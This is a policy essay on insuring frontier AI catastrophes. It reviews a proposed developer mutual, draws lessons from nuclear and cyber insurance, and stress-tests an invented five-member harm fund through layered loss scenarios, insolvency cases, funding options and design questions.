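In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026), Trout, Kvist and Dattani proposed that frontier developers set up their own mutual insurer, which would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pay for shared safety research. The proposal starts from the criticism that courts are slow and lack expertise, and that most cases end in a settlement drafted by lawyers instead of an expert investigation. All three authors work for AIUC, which sells AI insurance.

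A mutual could also pay for inspections that no member would buy alone. Suppose five developers share losses equally, and one of them has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident. Inspections that halved this chance would reduce the expected loss by $50 million a year. Each member would save $10 million, so none would spend more than that on its own. Through the mutual, they could spend anything less than $50 million and still save money.

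The American nuclear industry has an insurer of this kind, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). When the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, the plant's owner had only $300 million of property insurance for a cleanup that cost about $1 billion. Reactor owners set up NEIL in 1980. It covers damage to members' plants and some of the income they lose when a plant cannot run, and it can charge members more after large losses. Members must also belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's inspection body, whose ratings affect their premiums.

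NEIL mainly protects its members' own property, whereas an AI mutual would mostly pay for harm to other people. Reactor owners want a NEIL claim paid quickly and fairly because they may need to make the next one. AI developers might prefer their mutual to dispute victims' claims, since they would fund every payment. A government that approved an AI mutual should therefore give victims the right to claim from it directly and to appeal to an independent body.

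Secrecy would be a greater obstacle than in the nuclear industry. INPO sends experienced staff from one company to inspect another's plant. Anthropic redacted METR's report to keep information from other developers, so it is unlikely to let their engineers examine its systems. The mutual could employ its own inspectors and give members only their conclusions, but members would then lose some of the benefit of being reviewed by people who build similar models.

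Members might also agree on weak standards to save money, or on standards too expensive for newcomers to meet. A regulator would have to approve the rules and guarantee that any developer who met them could join.

### Whether insurers reduce risk

Insurers could make AI safer by charging less to customers with good safeguards, refusing dangerous customers, inspecting the ones they accept, and funding research. But insurance also creates moral hazard. In a 2025 analysis that AIUC did not fund, Trout examines when the safety benefits outweigh the moral hazard.

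He finds that insurers have the most room to improve safety where companies would otherwise take far too little care. This is more likely for catastrophes that harm bystanders than for faulty products, because customers can leave a company whose products fail them. Whether insurers do improve safety depends on the companies and risks they cover, the type of insurer and how they compete. Some have spread better safety practices, but others have cut prices to win customers, or helped customers satisfy checklists and hide information.

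Trout prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, that covers a few large developers for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He does not expect the market to create one, so the government would have to require narrow but deep cover. It would also have to prohibit developers from meeting the requirement with a pure captive, because a developer that insured itself this way would give no other company a reason to inspect it.

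On several of these points, frontier AI falls between nuclear power and cybersecurity:

| | Nuclear power | Cybersecurity | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies to insure | A few dozen | Many thousands | A handful |
| Insurers | One mutual for most plant damage | Many competitors | A few, with small limits |
| Change in the risk | Slow | Fast | Very fast |
| Knowledge of what prevents accidents | Good | Fair | Limited |

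Insurers' record in cybersecurity is weak. For years they competed for a growing market and relied heavily on questionnaires that customers filled in themselves. They raised prices and began to require basic protections, such as a second login step, only after large ransomware losses in 2020 and 2021. These changes probably prevented some attacks.

Insurers also learned less from those attacks than they could have. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods reported in 2023 that lawyers often run the investigation after a breach and discourage technical experts from writing a report that could be used in court. An AI harm fund could avoid this by refusing to pay large claims until it receives a full technical report, as Trout and colleagues suggest for insurers. It would have to pay victims first and withhold money only from the developer, so that victims don't go unpaid when the developer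 fails to report.

The same report describes a better example from medicine. The Closed Claims Project pooled data on malpractice claims and used it to improve medical practice, which helped to reduce deaths sharply. Doctors perform similar procedures many times, so their errors form patterns. Pooled AI claims could help reduce common failures in the same way, but would provide little information about a catastrophe that has never happened.

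American reactors became more reliable after INPO and NEIL began work. The average reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in 1980 and less than once a year by the late 1990s. Nobody can say how much of this came from insurance, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and owners earn more from a reactor that keeps running.

Peer inspection has also failed when the inspectors could not enforce their findings. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives left in 1988. An AI mutual would probably need similar support from a regulator that can stop a developer from training or releasing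 a model, because a developer racing its rivals may choose to pay a higher premium rather than accept a delay.

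## Assembling and testing an AI harm fund: a worked example

This example uses an invented fund with five members, all frontier developers of equal size. The fund pays for direct losses from large accidents and leaves smaller claims to the courts. Its amounts are also invented, and are round numbers for testing the design, not estimates of what AI accidents would cost.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount | When the money is available |
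|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | The developer at fault | First $1 billion | At once, from a trust |
| Prefunded layer | All five, through a levy of $2 billion a year | Next $10 billion, once full | At once |
| Retrospective assessments | All five, up to $10 billion each | Next $50 billion | At most $2 billion a year from each |
| Backstop | The state decides | Anything above $61 billion | Unknown |

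Ignoring interest, the levy fills the prefunded layer in five years. Each developer pays $400 million a year, which is about 0.6% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. After an accident, a developer would owe at most $2 billion in any year, or about 3% of that revenue. Both amounts look affordable for a large developer as long as its revenue holds up.

### Running losses through the fund

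The table shows what each layer would pay, in billions of dollars. It assumes that the retention is safe in its trust even if the developer at fault goes bankrupt.

| Test | Retention | Cash | Assessments | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion loss, full fund | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $50 billion loss, full fund | 1 | 10 | 39 | 0 |
| $50 billion loss at the end of year two | 1 | 4 | 45 | 0 |
| $50 billion loss, full fund, two members insolvent | 1 | 10 | 30 | 9 |
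| $50 billion loss at the end of year two, two members insolvent | 1 | 4 | 30 | 15 |
| $1 trillion loss, full fund | 1 | 10 | 50 | 939 |

The fund easily covers the $2 billion loss. It pays victims at once, and six months of the levy replaces what it spent.

After a $50 billion loss, only $11 billion is available immediately. Each developer owes another $7.8 billion, which takes almost four years to pay at $2 billion a year. A business that has lost its premises may not survive that long.

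The fund could pay everyone sooner by borrowing the $39 billion from the government. At 4% interest, the developers would repay $43.3 billion over five years, or $8.7 billion a year, which is within their $10 billion yearly limit. But a $61 billion accident would use up that limit and leave nothing to pay interest. Five yearly payments of $10 billion can repay a loan of only $44.5 billion, so a fund that pays at once covers about $55.5 billion. Its rules should either add interest on top of the limit or state the lower coverage figure.

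The fund is weakest while it is filling up. At the end of year two it holds $4 billion, so a $50 billion accident would need $45 billion of assessments, and only a tenth of the victims' money would be available at first. The government could fix this by lending the missing $6 billion on the day of the accident and recovering it from later levies.

A second accident would be a harder test. Suppose it causes another $50 billion loss a year after the first, just after the developers have made their first payment. If each developer's $2 billion yearly maximum covers all accidents together, the new victims get almost nothing from the assessments for three years and receive their last payment after eight years. If the maximum applies to each accident separately, they are paid faster, but each developer may owe $4 billion a year.

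The fund would cover about 6% of a $1 trillion loss. If it paid every claim in the same proportion, a family that had lost $300,000 would get $18,300. The fund should therefore pay claims for medical care and living costs before claims for lost profits. A loss is more likely to reach this scale if it includes damage to the wider economy. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slowdown. The fund could not cover losses that large and should not promise to.

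### When one accident weakens every member

Assuming that two of the five members are insolvent may be reasonable even for companies this large, because an accident that needs $39 billion of assessments could also cut the value of every company that has to pay them.

Suppose each of the five members has a 10% chance of being unable to pay after a large accident. If these failures are unrelated, there is an 8% chance that two or more members fail and almost no chance that all five do. The expected shortfall on a $50 billion loss is about $0.8 billion. If the same shock ruins either all five members or none, each member's chance of failing is still 10%, but there is now also a 10% chance that all five fail together, and the expected shortfall rises to $3.9 billion.

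Anthropic warned investors in its October filing that a serious incident involving "any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Trout recounts a precedent in nuclear power, where public and regulatory reactions to Three Mile Island and Fukushima hurt reactor owners who had nothing to do with either accident. Those accidents and Chernobyl also strengthened campaigns against nuclear power in countries such as Germany and Switzerland.

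AI companies' shares can fall together even without an accident. On 5 November 2026 the S&P 500 index of American shares fell 4.4% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 5.5%, according to KIRO 7's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). Companies involved in building data centers led the fall, because investors feared that Democratic victories in the midterm elections would bring moratoriums on construction. A one-day drop of that size does not make a large company insolvent. But an accident that killed people would give politicians a much stronger reason for a moratorium than an election result.

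The evidence from September is more encouraging. After the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for stronger safety measures and a possible slowdown, Nvidia's shares fell by more than 3% and those of several other chipmakers fell by 5% to 6%, but Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose by 1% to 2% (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*). One analyst said they rose because the large technology companies could stop building data centers and earn more cash from the ones they had.

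Members with other businesses might therefore be able to pay even if AI development stopped. But investors were reacting to talk of a slowdown, not to a disaster that had left the industry with a $39 billion bill. Oil prices and interest rates were also rising that day, so the talk of a slowdown may not explain all the share price movements.

The severity of the test should therefore depend on who the members are. If three members earn most of their money elsewhere and two depend on AI, testing for two insolvencies is reasonable. If all five depend on AI, the government should assume that all five might fail. A full fund would then pay $11 billion of the $50 billion.

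Members may also depend on each other. According to Ortutay, Anthropic gets much of its revenue from a small number of customers and distribution channels, including SpaceX and Microsoft, which also develop AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says this makes trouble more likely to spread. For example, a chipmaker might invest in a developer that uses the money to buy its chips. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both an investment and a customer.

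### Making the assessments more reliable

Any solution has to provide money that does not depend on the members' finances after the accident. The table compares three ways of filling the $9 billion gap that two insolvencies leave in the funds to cover a $50 billion loss. It assumes that cash and collateral earn 4 percentage points less than they could elsewhere, and that catastrophe bonds pay investors 12% a year, the middle of the range Reti and Weil suggested.

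| Change to the fund | Paid if two members fail | Paid if all five fail | Extra cost each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $41 billion | $11 billion | None |
| $4.5 billion of collateral from each member | $50 billion | $33.5 billion | $900 million |
| $9 billion of catastrophe bonds | $50 billion | $20 billion | $1.1 billion |
| A cash layer of $19 billion | $50 billion | $20 billion | $360 million |

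Collateral pays the most if every member fails, but only because it ties up $22.5 billion instead of $9 billion. The same $22.5 billion in the shared cash layer would pay just as much in that case, and more if only some members failed, because the fund could spend all of it on victims. The advantage of collateral is that a developer gets its money back if it leaves the industry without causing an accident. The collateral should be cash or government bonds, because a developer's shares, and perhaps its AI chips, would lose value just when the fund needed to sell them.

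A larger cash layer is the cheapest of the three to maintain, but filling it at $2 billion a year would take nine and a half years. Catastrophe bonds cost three times as much but can provide the money as soon as investors buy them. The fund could therefore start with bonds and replace them as its cash builds up.

It should keep that cash out of the stock market. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading AI-related companies produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. If the fund kept 64% of its money in shares, as the typical investor-owned reactor trust does, a 30% fall in share prices would reduce $10 billion to $8.1 billion. Short-term government bonds earn less but are much more likely to hold their value.

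The law could also let the fund collect before a bankrupt developer's other creditors. Suppose a failed developer has $20 billion of assets and owes $10 billion to the fund and $90 billion to everyone else. If all creditors are paid in proportion to what they are owed, the fund gets $2 billion. If it has priority, it gets the full $10 billion.

Lenders would object, and there are many of them. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that large technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year. New lenders could charge more interest to allow for the fund's priority, and this might be useful if riskier developers paid the most. Applying the rule to existing loans would be less fair.

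Priority is also worth little if the developer has nothing to sell. Trout found in 2025 that the assets of AI start-ups were mostly algorithms, reputation and staff. Employees can leave, and California, where many of them work, does not enforce noncompete agreements. Even when there are assets to sell, a bankruptcy court may take years to distribute the proceeds.

A sensible fund would combine these measures. It could give itself priority from the start, use bonds or a government credit line while its cash layer grows, and require collateral only from members that depend heavily on AI. That would make the first $61 billion more reliable but would not help cover losses above that amount.

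### Eight questions to ask about any fund

The questions below are in order, from the first estimate to the last payment. The earlier funds show that one bad answer can do a lot of damage even when the others are good.

1. Who estimates the losses? It should not be the companies that pay, or a formula that nobody updates. The American minimum for reactor funds still relies on studies from 1978 and 1980. The invented fund does badly here, since its $61 billion comes from adding up round numbers.

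2. Who holds the money? If each developer keeps its own share, the fund has only promises. Peabody, Arch and Alpha had about $2.3 billion of self-bonds when they went bankrupt.

3. When does the levy end? A fixed date is a bad answer because opponents only have to wait. The Superfund taxes lapsed this way for more than 26 years. The invented levy should stop when the balance reaches $10 billion and restart automatically when it falls.

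4. What is capped, and does the cap rise? The vaccine program still pays no more than $250,000 for pain and suffering, the same as in 1986. If prices rose by 3% a year and the invented fund's limits stayed the same, its $61 billion would be worth only $34 billion in today's money after 20 years.

5. What happens if a member is sold or goes bankrupt? Oil companies could sell old wells to small firms, which were less likely to plug them. A developer could similarly move a risky model into a subsidiary with few assets. The fund should have to approve such transfers and be able to collect from the parent company.

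6. Who can withdraw or divert the money? It is a bad sign if the legislature can use the levy to replace money it already provides, as Congress did after the Superfund taxes returned. A trust that can pay only victims and its own running costs would be safer.

7. What triggers a new estimate? Waiting for the bill is too late, because the customers who benefited may no longer be paying. At Sellafield, a £29 billion increase came after the reprocessing business had closed. Sweden reviews its estimates every three years while its reactors are still earning, and an AI harm fund would need to do so more often.

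8. Who pays above the top? Price-Anderson requires Congress to consider the matter but provides no money, and Japan had to invent an answer after Fukushima. The invented fund also fails this test, because "the state decides" tells victims nothing.

The state could promise to cover a further layer above $61 billion, or say plainly that it will not. A promise could also help private insurers. CSIS notes that Britain in 1993 and the United States in 2002 had to support terrorism insurance after attacks drove insurers out of the market. In return, the state could charge a fee and require better security. Trout and colleagues suggest that the state could also share summary scores from classified tests of AI models, which would help the fund set its charges.

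Trout and colleagues argue that governments cannot credibly rule out rescuing the public after a disaster, so they already carry the risk without being paid for it. But the rescue might be smaller than people expect. The Bank of England warns that rising public debt is reducing governments' capacity to respond to shocks, and an AI disaster that caused a recession would also reduce tax revenue.

### Objections to having a fund at all

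A fund could protect large developers from new competitors if smaller companies can't afford to join. The invented fund can demand $2 billion a year from each member after an accident, which is four times the revenue of a company with $500 million in annual revenue. Assessments should therefore depend on size, and the smallest developers could be exempt. A bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives uses a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue for its audit requirements, according to CSIS.

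An exempt small company can still cause a large accident. The fund should pay those victims too, much as British motor insurers jointly pay people injured by uninsured drivers. Large developers would then be paying for accidents caused by their competitors, but otherwise the victims would get nothing.

Open models are a harder case. Their users often pay nothing, so a developer that publishes a model's weights receives only a small part of the benefit. A charge equal to the model's full expected harm could stop a release that would have done more good than harm. The government could limit the charge to the most capable models and pay part of it when a release has clear public value, such as for medical research. Some developers would still decide not to publish, which would be a loss if their models were safe.

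Another worry is that developers would treat their payments as permission to cause harm. The invented fund is open to this criticism. After a $50 billion accident, the developer at fault would pay $8.8 billion and each of its rivals $7.8 billion, so a developer would pay only $1 billion more for being at fault.

The fund can largely fix this by paying victims first and recovering the money from the developer at fault. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments, which would total $31.2 billion here, as loans. He also suggests restricting the developer's access to government grants and to rules that protect companies from liability. Paying into the fund should not give anyone immunity from prosecution or stop a regulator from shutting down a dangerous system.

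Even so, a fund might not change developers' behavior much. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in case of an accident, because the race with their rivals matters more to them. If he is right, the fund would be unlikely to make them much more reckless, but it would also be a poor substitute for safety rules.

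Economists may object to leaving $10 billion idle, which costs the five developers $400 million a year in lost returns, or $80 million each, on the same 4-point assumption. A government promise to lend the money after an accident would cost less, but taxpayers would lose money if the developers failed before repaying. The case for a large cash layer is therefore strongest when the developers are likely to fail together.

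Developers might also move abroad. The levy alone is probably too small to make them leave, but the possibility of a $10 billion assessment might be enough. Basing both on sales within the country would remove most of the incentive to move, because a developer would owe the same wherever it had its headquarters. The international oil funds similarly charge the companies that receive oil, not the country where the tanker is registered.

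This would not reach a foreign developer that publishes its weights and sells nothing in the country. If its model caused an accident there, the other developers would have to cover the loss or the victims would go unpaid. An agreement between the main AI-producing countries would solve more of the problem, but it would be hard to negotiate.

Finally, some people think ordinary liability and private insurance are enough, and for most claims they are probably right. Air Canada paid its customer without a fund, and Anthropic could afford a $1.5 billion settlement. The invented fund would not cover either case, because neither was a large accident.

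Larger accidents are different because a developer may not have enough money to pay what a court decides it owes. Courts are also slow. BP's trust paid victims of the Deepwater Horizon spill years before a judge ruled on the company's negligence.

A fund still needs good liability law. If courts rarely held developers responsible, the fund would have no one to recover its money from, and careful developers would pay for careless ones.
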